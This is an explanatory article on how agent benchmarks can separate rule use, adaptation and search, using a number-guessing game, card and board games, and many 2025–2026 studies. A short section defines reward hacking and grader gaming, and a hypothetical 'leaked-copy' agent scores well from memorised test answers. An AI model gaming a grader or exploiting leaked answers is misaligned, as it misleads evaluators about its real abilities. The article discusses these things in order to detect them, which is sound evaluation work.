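# Separating rule use, adaptation and search when benchmarks test AI agents

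## Three abilities that one score combines

An AI agent is an AI system that takes an action, sees the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Developers give them work such as fixing software bugs, booking flights or playing games, and use benchmarks to measure how well they do it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The public usually sees the result as one number, such as the share of tasks an agent completed.

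Agents can get the same benchmark score through different abilities. An agent may do well because it already knows the task's rules, because it learns from feedback during the test, or because it searches efficiently for an unknown answer. It may also do well because of a flaw in the test. The reason matters to anyone who wants to rely on the agent elsewhere, since a memorised rule is of little use once the rule changes.

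### The parts of an agent benchmark

The environment is the program, game or computer system the agent acts in, such as a code repository or a copy of an airline's booking database. A task is an instruction and a starting state of the environment, and a trial is one attempt at a task.

A language model only produces text. Other software, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into actions, runs them, returns the results and, in many systems, keeps notes between steps. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, because one model can get substantially different results under different scaffolds. Their collection covers 343 models and 221 scaffolds in 745 combinations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise says that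 evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. If a score rises after engineers add a better memory to the harness, the model may be no more capable.

Every test also has a budget, a limit on actions, attempts, money or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The budget partly determines which abilities raise the score, because with unlimited guesses even a careless search eventually succeeds.

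A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then checks the work. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a trial, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can miss good work. On one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the test as written.

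The last part is the rule that turns the grader's findings into a score. In the notation of Krsteski and colleagues, each check *i* of a trial gives a result *r*ᵢ, and a scoring rule *f* combines the results into S = f(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ). Under an "all-pass" rule, S is 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes nine checks out of ten gets 0, and so does an agent that passes none. Many patterns of results give S = 0, so a reader can't tell from that score which checks failed.

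Averaging over tasks and trials loses more detail, and the evaluator also chooses how to combine the results. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent trial will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, which is Anthropic's example, and at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time.

### Rule use, adaptation and search

Rule use means applying rules that the agent already knows or that its instructions contain. A customer-service agent uses a rule when it refuses a refund after 30 days because the policy in its instructions doesn't allow one.

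Adaptation is a change in behaviour that results from feedback during the test and improves later results. Scores that rise only because the later tasks were easier do not show adaptation. An agent that changes its approach after every failure but does no better has not adapted in this sense either.

Search is choosing what to try next, under a budget, while the answer is still unknown. Searching well includes making good probes, which are actions an agent takes to gain information rather than to raise its score. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) contrasts its tests, in which agents can construct probes before they make decisions, with earlier ones in which models had to infer a rule from evidence the designers had fixed in advance. An agent tested on fixed evidence may be good at inferring rules, but it has had no chance to search.

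### Three meanings of "exploitation"

Research on agents uses the word "exploitation" in at least three ways, and only one of them implies that something went wrong.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent needs both to exploit, by doing what has earned rewards before, and to explore, by trying something else that might earn more. Exploitation in this sense is rule use, provided that the rules include whatever the agent has just learned.

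Most early studies of language models tested exploration and exploitation together. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models tasks that required only one at a time. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measured the return that optimal exploitation would have achieved, and used this to split an agent's missing reward into a part due to poor exploration and a part due to poor exploitation.

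In game theory, exploiting an opponent means adjusting to their mistakes to win more. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes the trade-off in poker between doing this and playing an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, but against a weak one it earns less than the player could. For example, bluffing loses money against somebody who never folds, so a player who notices this and stops bluffing will win more. But the adjusted strategy has weaknesses of its own, which cost the player money if they have misjudged the opponent. Exploitability measures this danger. It equals the expected winnings of the opponent best suited to beat a strategy, minus what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

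The remaining sense concerns the test itself. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, they call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the designers built it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets information that gives the answer away, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task in the intended spirit. Such behaviour is also commonly called "reward hacking", which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, defines as "pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work". The term "test exploit" covers all of these and is hard to confuse with the other two senses.

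Saying only that an agent "learned to exploit its environment" could therefore be praise or an accusation, depending on whether the agent exploited its own knowledge, an opponent's habits or a defect in the test.

### One guessing game in three versions

A number-guessing game makes the three abilities easier to tell apart. It comes from *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), a set of text games for studying whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. In each task the agent has to find a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000. After every guess it learns whether the number is greater than, less than or equal to the guess. It has at most 30 guesses, and a correct answer on guess *t* earns a reward of 1 − 0.02*t*.

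In the example Mittal and colleagues use to explain the game, every hidden number in the series is either 137 or 793, a fact the instructions leave out. Their imagined agent takes nine guesses on the first task and one on the tenth, because by then it has seen the two numbers recur.

Mittal and colleagues also vary how much the agent knows in advance, but even in their fullest instructions they tell it that the numbers come from a small set, but not which ones. The three versions below extend their game, and the agents that play them are hypothetical.

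The *told* version tests rule use, because the instructions name the pair and the agent has nothing to discover. The agent guesses 137 and, if that is wrong, 793. When both numbers are equally common, it needs one guess half the time and two the other half, or 1.5 on average.

In the *random* version, every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely in every task. Earlier tasks give no information about later ones, so an agent's performance depends only on how well it searches. The standard method is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. With midpoints rounded down, it takes ten guesses to find either 137 (500, 250, 125, 187, 156, 140, 132, 136, 138, 137) or 793 (500, 750, 875, 812, 781, 796, 788, 792, 794, 793).

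The average over all targets is a little lower. Binary search finds one number on its first guess, two on its second, four on its third, and so on up to 256 on its ninth, which makes 511 numbers. The other 489 take ten guesses. The total is 8,987 guesses for 1,000 numbers, or about 9.0 each, and no method that relies on such comparisons can average less.

In the *recurring* version, the numbers always come from the pair but the instructions do not mention it. An agent has to search at first. It has adapted if it notices the pattern and changes its opening guess from 500 to 137, which reduces the guesses it needs from ten to 1.5.

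Binary search responds to feedback, since each "greater" or "less" decides the next guess, but it isn't adaptation, because the procedure stays the same from task to task. Adaptation begins when feedback from earlier tasks changes the procedure. Binary search could also be called rule use, since a language model knows it from training. For the test, the important distinction is between knowing how to look for the number and knowing where it is. Once an agent in the recurring version has found the pair, everything it does is rule use, with a rule it worked out for itself, so a score from that version always mixes the abilities.

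### How different agents tie

Three agents play 20 tasks of the recurring version. Suppose 137 and 793 each come up once in the first two tasks, once in the next two, and equally often in the remaining 16.

The *halving* agent uses binary search and needs ten guesses per search. It starts using the pattern only after four tasks, so its average is (4 × 10 + 16 × 1.5) / 20 = 3.2 guesses per task.

The *stepping* agent searches inefficiently. It goes up in fifties until it passes the number, then in tens, then in ones. That takes 14 guesses for 137 and 23 for 793, an average of 18.5. But it notices the pattern quickly and starts using the pair after two tasks, so its overall average is (2 × 18.5 + 18 × 1.5) / 20 = 3.2 guesses per task.

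The *leaked-copy* agent can neither search nor adapt. Its training data included a copy of the test with the answers, so it guesses the two remembered numbers from the start. Its average is 1.5, the best of the three.

| Agent | Guesses in tasks 1–2 | Average in tasks 3–4 | Average in tasks 5–20 | Average over all 20 | Average in the random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 and 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
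| Stepping | 14 and 23 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
| Leaked-copy | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | rarely finds the number |

The halving and stepping agents still tie when guesses are converted into LatentGym's reward, with both earning 0.936 per task. The leaked-copy agent earns 0.97. An agent that used binary search throughout and never noticed the pair would earn 0.80, which looks like a respectable score even though the agent learned nothing in 20 tasks.

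Agents with different abilities can tie because the average depends on two unknowns. Let *s* be the guesses an agent needs per search and *k* the number of tasks before it uses the pair. Its average over 20 tasks is (*ks* + (20 − *k*) × 1.5) / 20, which equals 3.2 whenever *k*(*s* − 1.5) = 34. Solutions include *k* = 2 with *s* = 18.5, *k* = 3 with *s* of about 12.8, and *k* = 4 with *s* = 10. We can rule out *k* = 1 because an agent cannot learn both numbers from one task, and *k* = 5 because it would require searches of 8.3 guesses, fewer than the best method averages on random targets. Several candidates still remain, and more tasks of the same kind would not distinguish between them if the results were reported as one average.

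The results for each task would distinguish the agents. The halving agent's curve stays at ten for four tasks and then drops, while the stepping agent's starts higher and drops sooner. The height before the drop reflects search, and the position of the drop reflects adaptation. The leaked-copy agent's curve has no drop, and the leak is evident from its first task. An agent without inside knowledge that is looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 can cover only three numbers in two guesses: the opening guess, one follow-up for "greater" and one for "less". Its chance of succeeding by luck is therefore 0.3%. Repeated first-task results like this, with different hidden pairs, would be very hard to explain without inside knowledge.

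With a curve, however, the faster an agent adapts, the fewer tasks show how it searches. Only two tasks show how the stepping agent searches, and their counts of 14 and 23 guesses are a poor basis for an estimate. The random version measures search better because every task requires it. In that version, the halving agent averages 9.0 guesses and the stepping agent about 17.7. The leaked-copy agent tries its two numbers and then has no method left. If it uses the rest of its 30 guesses on other numbers picked at random, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

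A leaked-copy agent that could also search would pass the random version. The evaluator can catch it by running the recurring version with a new pair of numbers, kept secret until the test, so that remembering the old pair doesn't help. The told version doesn't separate these agents, since they all average 1.5 guesses there, but it is useful as a control. If an agent still took ten guesses after reading both numbers in its instructions, the evaluator could infer little about its ability to notice patterns from a poor result in the recurring version.

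### Whether this matters outside a toy game

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally. If a benchmark's items depend on several abilities, two systems can have identical totals but different abilities. The proof uses two items that depend on different abilities and two systems with opposite strengths, so that each system gains on one item what it loses on the other. The halving and stepping agents differ in the same way, with one stronger at search and the other at adaptation.

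Benchmarks that draw on several abilities seem to be common. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, identified the parts of three language models that mattered for each of ten abilities, disabled those parts, and measured the effect on ten widely used benchmarks. Most of the ten benchmarks depended on several of the abilities.

The halving and stepping agents show that two agents with the same average can have different abilities, but not how often this happens. If stronger models are better at everything, agents with the same average will usually have similar abilities, and such cases will be rare. Some evidence supports this. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of question-and-answer benchmarks, and the best-fitting structure included a general factor common to all the benchmarks. *Disentangling Exploration* likewise found that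 models with better language understanding and reasoning tended to explore better.

But the best-fitting structure also had a separate factor for each benchmark, so general ability did not fully explain the scores. Krsteski and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and Wang that language models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of items. Some of that disagreement may be chance, and the finding concerns single answers, not sequences of actions.

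Interactive tests provide more direct evidence. Harris and Slivkins found that the models of early 2025 were useful for exploration when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates. At exploitation, the non-reasoning models did worse than a simple linear regression even when given tools and summaries. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) put agents into newly designed games with hidden rules and found that they could learn the rules from experience but still struggle to build an effective strategy from them. Such an agent would do well on a test of what it had learned but poorly on a test of how well it played, and an average of the two scores would not accurately reflect either ability.

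## Using known rules and known opponents

An agent can know a rule and still apply it badly. The agents in Learn2Play Bench did this with rules they had worked out themselves, and agents also do it with rules given in their instructions. A test of rule use must therefore exclude missing knowledge as the cause of a failure.

### Testing rule use alone

An agent uses a set of rules correctly if it already knows the rules, from its instructions or its training, and chooses an action that is correct under them in its situation. To test this alone, an evaluator gives the agent all the rules and every relevant fact about the situation, so that it has nothing to explore, and scores only whether its actions are correct.

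In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a test like this from simple addition. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

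Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of *t* correct steps in a row is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, this drops below one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after 693. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When they edited the record of earlier turns to contain more errors, models made more mistakes. Models that reason in text before answering did not show this effect. In tests of how many steps a model could complete in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A low completion rate on a long task is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't know the rules, and an evaluator should report accuracy per step alongside it.

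The form of the rules may also matter. In *ExplorationBench* (2026), systems that received the complete rules of a small invented logic solved 96–100% of the tasks. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put new knowledge into long documents, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual of a new product. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved only 23.7% of those tasks, and many failures occurred because models ignored what the document said. The two benchmarks tested different models, and some CL-bench tasks require finding patterns in data, so the length of the documents is only one possible cause of the gap.

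### Blocking recall from training

Putting the rules in the prompt lets the evaluator know which rules the agent has. If the agent relies on its training instead, the evaluator has to guess what it knows, and the training data may contain the answer as well as the rule. In chess, a model is using a rule if it remembers how a knight moves and works out a good move from that, but not if it just recalls the published solution to a puzzle.

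The simplest way to prevent models from recalling answers is to generate the tasks. Sinha and colleagues drew the numbers in their dictionary at random, so no model could have seen the totals before. Generating tasks works less well for famous games, because the published strategy still applies to new positions.

Another way is to disguise the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a 3×3 square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so the best moves are the same as in tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds five to every number and raises the target to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 95.6% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe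 and 99.1% of the time in the harder version, so it evidently didn't need the familiar board. Only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries in the harder version named the original game. But when the same game was presented as a story about jumping across a river, its rate fell to 70.3%. Disguises are also limited because a model that recognizes the original game can still use what it remembers about it.

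Designers can also write new content. For CL-bench, experts invented material, altered real material, or used specialist and very recent sources. To check whether a model could solve the tasks from what it already knew, Dou and colleagues withheld the documents, and the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks. Any test that supplies its own rules can include this control. If a model does nearly as well without the rules, its score with them is little evidence that it can use rules.

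### TCG-Bench and its private cards

Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, combined new content with secrecy. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a two-player trading card game. Each player starts with ten life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Anyone can download the game engine, which fixes the order of a turn, the types of card and the conditions for winning. The 30 cards in the official test are private. A model receives the rules and card descriptions when it plays, but it can't have studied strategies for those cards beforehand. If the cards leak, the designers can replace them and keep the engine.

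Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them from expert play of the game. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. This shows how much practice can inflate a score, but not that the model had memorised answers. It may have learned to play better, or only to write its moves in the required format.

Scores can depend heavily on how the software reads a model's moves. In their main results, Alrashed and colleagues replaced any move the software couldn't read with a random legal one. When they instead searched the whole response for a legal move, Qwen3-235B's win rate against a weak opponent rose from about 20% to about 33%. The stricter method had therefore understated how well the model could apply the rules.

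The opponent in TCG-Bench tries out each legal move by playing the rest of the game at random *k* times, then picks the move that won most often. A larger *k* makes the opponent stronger. The models' average win rate was 35.8% at *k* = 1, 13.1% at *k* = 5, 10.7% at *k* = 10 and 2.5% at *k* = 1,000. These averages may not all cover the same models, because several have no published result at some values of *k*, but individual models show the same decline. Qwen3-32B went from 45.0% at *k* = 1 to 13.3% at *k* = 10. Its knowledge of the rules didn't change, so a win rate in this game measures planning against a particular opponent as well as rule use.

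### Is a memorised opening rule use?

An agent that correctly plays a memorised chess opening could be said to follow a rule such as "in this position, move this piece here", which counts as rule use under the definition above. But that rule covers a single position, and people who test agents on chess usually want to know whether they can apply the rules of chess. For that purpose, playing a memorised opening counts as recall. Testers can distinguish the two by keeping the rules of chess the same and changing the position.

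Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They created the less familiar positions by playing 20 random moves, ten for each side, from the normal starting position. They created the least familiar ones by placing pieces on the board at random. The table gives the share of illegal moves at the lowest reasoning setting.

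| Model | Familiar openings | After 20 random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Illegal moves in strange positions are better evidence of trouble applying the rules than bad moves are, because the positions may be harder to play well but the rules are the same. Some of Claude's errors were in notation, since 14.4% of its answers contained no readable move and were counted as illegal. For Gemini that figure was under 0.5%, so notation can't explain its increase in illegal moves. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves at a moderate reasoning setting than at a minimal one. Even at the moderate setting, it lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move on the scattered boards, with each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns.

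A model can also rely on recall without having seen the exact position. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model called KinGPT only on chess positions and their best moves. It has 25 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess games and writing, has about 3 billion. On checkmate puzzles, the best version of KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for the better version of ChessGPT. Tang had removed the test positions from the puzzles used for training, so KinGPT was not simply looking up answers. Yet a version trained only on positions from complete games produced a legal move just 28.3% of the time, though much of the difference may be because it had seen only about 55,000 positions instead of 13 million. Earlier researchers had taken a high puzzle score as a sign that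 ChessGPT could apply the rules of chess, but a model can achieve one by matching patterns in one kind of position.

### Opponents as part of the environment

An opponent is also part of the environment. If it follows a fixed policy, meaning a set probability for each action in each situation, an agent that knows those probabilities can calculate its best reply, and playing that reply is rule use. Working out the probabilities from the opponent's moves is adaptation.

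The best reply to one opponent may lose badly to another, which is the danger that exploitability measures. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, the formula for a strategy π is

expl(π) = max over π′ of *u*₂(π, π′) − *v*₂

Here *u*₂(π, π′) is the opponent's average winnings when it plays π′ against π, and *v*₂ is its winnings when both sides play perfectly. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

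In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, so that *v*₂ is zero. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The average result of each reply per round is:

- paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25
- rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Always playing paper is the best reply. The equilibrium strategy plays each action a third of the time and earns 0 on average. But an opponent who switches to scissors beats always-paper every round, so always-paper has an exploitability of 1, compared with 0 for the equilibrium strategy.

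The choice between them depends on how sure the agent is that the opponent has the habit. If the opponent has it with probability *c* and otherwise plays only scissors, always-paper earns an average of 0.25*c* − (1 − *c*) per round, which is positive only when *c* is above 0.8. An agent that has correctly noticed that the opponent favors rock should still stay with the equilibrium strategy if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a trap.

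### Random, fallible and perfect opponents

Rada and Lisý tested nine language models against three kinds of opponent to see how much the opponent matters. The first chose its moves at random. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by simulating games, with a search budget small enough that it still made some mistakes. The third played perfectly.

Nim gives the clearest results. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and whoever takes the last object loses. From the starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second player can always win. Each model played 100 games against each opponent and moved first in half of them, so it could win at most 50 games against the perfect player.

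| Model | Wins against random | Wins against tree search | Wins against perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 68 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie against both the random player and the perfect player, but not against tree search, which makes mistakes. GPT-5.4 won every game it could against the perfect player. If it also won all 50 games from the winning side against tree search, it won 36 of 50 from the losing side, where it could win only if the opponent made a mistake. Gemini won all 50 from the losing side. A score based on perfect play doesn't measure this difference, because every move from a lost position loses to a perfect player, while some moves give a fallible player more chances to make a mistake.

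In Connect Four, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against the random player and lost all ten to tree search, after about ten of their own moves on average. Ten games per opponent is a small sample, but a combined win rate of 50% would describe neither result.

Weaker opponents aren't always easier to play against. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect player and failed to produce a usable move in 8. Against tree search, it drew only 68 and failed to produce a usable move in 23. Rada and Lisý suspect that tree search's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. If they are right, this is another case of the memorised-opening problem, caused here by the opponent's play.

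### SAGE: departing from equilibrium with some protection

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to exploit opponents' habits without giving up the safety of equilibrium play. The system shows a language model how often a near-equilibrium strategy would choose each action, along with an estimate of the opponent's style, such as "bluffs often" or "rarely folds". It also uses similar earlier games to suggest possibilities the model may have overlooked. In one poker hand, SAGE held a jack and the shared card was a king. The equilibrium strategy would have checked 99.3% of the time, but SAGE bet because the opponent seemed likely to fold, and it won the hand.

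Chen and colleagues tested SAGE against six styles of opponent in each of three games. In Goofspiel, a bidding game, SAGE scored 2.74 points per game, compared with 1.44 for the same language model alone and 1.08 for the equilibrium strategy alone. In the same order, the results were 1.14, 0.78 and 0.91 chips in Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, and 0.49, 0.22 and 0.37 points in Liar's Dice.

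SAGE gained mainly against opponents with regular habits. Without its estimate of the opponent's style, it scored 0.97 fewer points per game in Goofspiel, where it had identified every style correctly, but only 0.06 fewer in Liar's Dice, where it had misidentified two. It had little or no advantage against random or equilibrium players. Theory predicts this for equilibrium players, who cannot be exploited.

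The test also favoured SAGE, because the styles it chose between were those of the opponents it faced. It had no list of styles for the ten other agents it played, and in Leduc Hold'em its average result was positive against only five of them. It lost almost three chips per game to an agent that used the same language model with equilibrium guidance but no estimate of the opponent.

### Deciding to randomise

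Equilibrium play often requires random moves, and language models are bad at producing them. A model may play predictably because it fails to identify when it should randomise, or because it can't randomise. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated these causes by supplying the randomness.

In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. Each round, both players pick an unused horse, and the player with the faster horse scores a point. If the horses tie, the players split the point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each choice, the software privately offered each model a randomly selected horse, which the model could accept or ignore. Five models played one another, and themselves, in series of ten tournaments. One set of instructions included the story behind the game and encouraged clever tactics,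 another gave only the rules, and a third stated that random choice was the equilibrium.

Yang measured how strongly a model's choices favoured the hypothesis that it was following the offers over the hypothesis that it was ignoring them. With *n* horses left, the model takes the offered horse with probability 1 − 0.4(*n* − 1)/*n* under the first hypothesis, which allows for some lapses, and with probability 1/*n* under the second. In the first round, accepting the offer multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by 4.6, and refusing it multiplies them by 0.4.

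The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, ignored the offers of a ready-made random move even after reading that random choice was the equilibrium. This looks like a failure of rule use, since they had both the rule and a way to follow it. The stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, accepted the offers more often when they had that hint and faced one another. Against weaker opponents, they stopped randomising and exploited predictable play. Refusing to randomise is therefore not always a mistake, so the measure has to be interpreted with the opponent in mind. It also can't detect a model that randomises without accepting the offers. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

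### Should beating weak opponents count?

One could object that exploitability gives too much weight to a perfect opponent. Most opponents have habits, and a player who only breaks even against someone who plays rock too often could be winning. Taking advantage of weak opponents is a skill, so a benchmark ought to reward it.

A benchmark should report how well an agent exploits known opponents, but in a separate column. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) argue that neither average winnings nor exploitability is generally enough by itself. They used 1,000-round matches and 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions, some of them deliberately weak. The table shows some of the results.

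| Player | Average winnings per match | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | −613.5 | 999.2 |
| Equilibrium | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Agent using the language model Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| RoberTot | 177.8 | 50.2 |
| PhasenBott | 232.3 | 111.7 |
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 |

Always-paper does badly here because many of the programs detect patterns and respond to them. The equilibrium player's 9.3 is noise, since its true exploitability is zero. Greenberg, which won one of the competitions, shows that a player can win heavily against weak opponents and still be hard to beat.

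Lanctot and colleagues also combine the columns by subtracting the loss from the winnings. This gives RoberTot 127.6 and PhasenBott 120.5, but the combined scores don't show that PhasenBott wins more on average and loses more than twice as much to its worst opponent. That difference matters when choosing a player to face beginners or a determined rival.

The winnings column should also include the opponents' names, because an agent can learn to beat those opponents and no others. Li, Schultz and colleagues (*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, 2026) guarded against this while developing game-playing programs. Once their programs had learned to beat an opponent, they replaced it with a stronger one.

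The other column is also limited, because the worst of 43 opponents may not be the worst possible one. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to beat each program, the average loss rose from 316 to 420 points per match. A low measured loss may only mean that nobody has searched hard enough for an opponent that can beat the program, as attacks on very strong Go programs have shown.

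## Adapting to feedback

An agent that doesn't know the rules or its opponent's habits has to work them out from the results of its actions. If it succeeds, its score should rise, but scores also rise for other reasons, so a rising score alone is not enough to show that the agent adapted.

### Isolating the effect of feedback

Adaptation is a causal notion, and the natural way to measure it is as a difference between two averages. For an agent's *n*th attempt:

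adaptation(*n*) = average score with earlier feedback kept − average score with earlier feedback withheld

The evaluator has to run the agent both with and without feedback, then subtract the second score from the first. This cancels out a high starting level and any answers the model remembers from training, since it can recall those without feedback. But the subtraction doesn't remove recall that feedback triggers. If a few rounds of feedback let a model recognise a familiar game, it may improve by retrieving rules it already had. Only testing on unfamiliar content can exclude that possibility.

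Extra attempts can also make an agent appear to improve if the evaluator reports its best score so far. Suppose an agent never learns and is equally likely to score 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 on every attempt. Its average score stays at 5, but its best score so far averages 5 after one attempt, 5.8 after two and 6.9 after ten, so a chart of best scores would show improvement. Evaluators can correct for this by spending the same budget on independent attempts that carry nothing over, then comparing the best of those scores with the best from the continuous run.

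### Learning slopes in invented games

Learn2Play Bench applies two of these controls. The hidden rules of its 20 text games often contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game for five or ten episodes, in three separate trials.

The benchmark reports an agent's average score and its improvement separately. The learning gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few (two at each end of a five-episode game, three in a ten-episode game). The learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores from all the episodes. An agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60 has an average of 48, a gain of 30 and a slope of 10 points per episode. An agent that scores 80 five times has a much higher average, but its gain and slope are both zero.

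Ranking models by average score gives a different winner from ranking them by slope, the points gained per episode. Among eleven models in the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, with a slope of 5.22. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged only 51.1 but had the steepest slope, 6.30. GPT-5 Mini came last on both measures.

*Learn2Play Bench* also includes an agent with no memory, whose harness deletes everything between episodes. With Kimi K3, this agent had a slope of 0.42, compared with 4.69 when the harness supplied the full record of earlier episodes. For Claude Opus 5, the slopes were −1.08 and 2.87. Almost all the improvement therefore depended on what the agent carried over. The formula above requires this comparison, and ExplorationBench has a no-feedback condition with a similar purpose. The agent without memory also shows the problem with best scores. With Kimi K3,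 it averaged 31.9 per episode, but its best episode in each trial averaged 54.7.

The form of the memory matters too. With Kimi K3, the plain record produced a steeper slope than four methods that process experience into lessons, instructions or workflows. One reason is that a summary can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, after a single combination failed, one of these methods produced an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With Opus 5, however, a method that writes short lessons did about as well as the plain record.

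A model's slope also depends on its harness. Opus 5's slope rose from 5.13 in the open-source harness OpenCode to 6.59 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 3.71 in OpenCode to 5.66 in OpenAI's Codex.

### Keeping the rule and changing the surface

An agent that replays the same game can improve by remembering which actions worked, without understanding why. This is still adaptation, since feedback caused the improvement, but it will help little when the game's details change. In half of the Learn2Play games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same. The researchers compared learning slopes in these games with those in a version where nothing changed.

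| Agent | Slope, same details each time | Slope, changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 appears to be the fastest learner in the first column but is the slowest in the second. In a game about pleasing bosses, it tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, while Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. With three trials per game, the small increases for Qwen and Codex may be noise, but Sonnet's slope fell by more than half, which is less likely to be noise.

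The same study compared agents with college students. The best student records had higher peak scores than any agent, averaging 84.3. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers selected the best of 21 to 30 participants in each game using the same score they reported. The behavioural differences are more informative. The top students varied their actions more from one episode to the next than agents did, and after a bad episode they set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

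### Finding a pattern without using it

A learning curve may be flat because the agent never found the pattern, or because it found the pattern but didn't change its behavior. LatentGym, the set of games that includes the number-guessing task, has examples of both.

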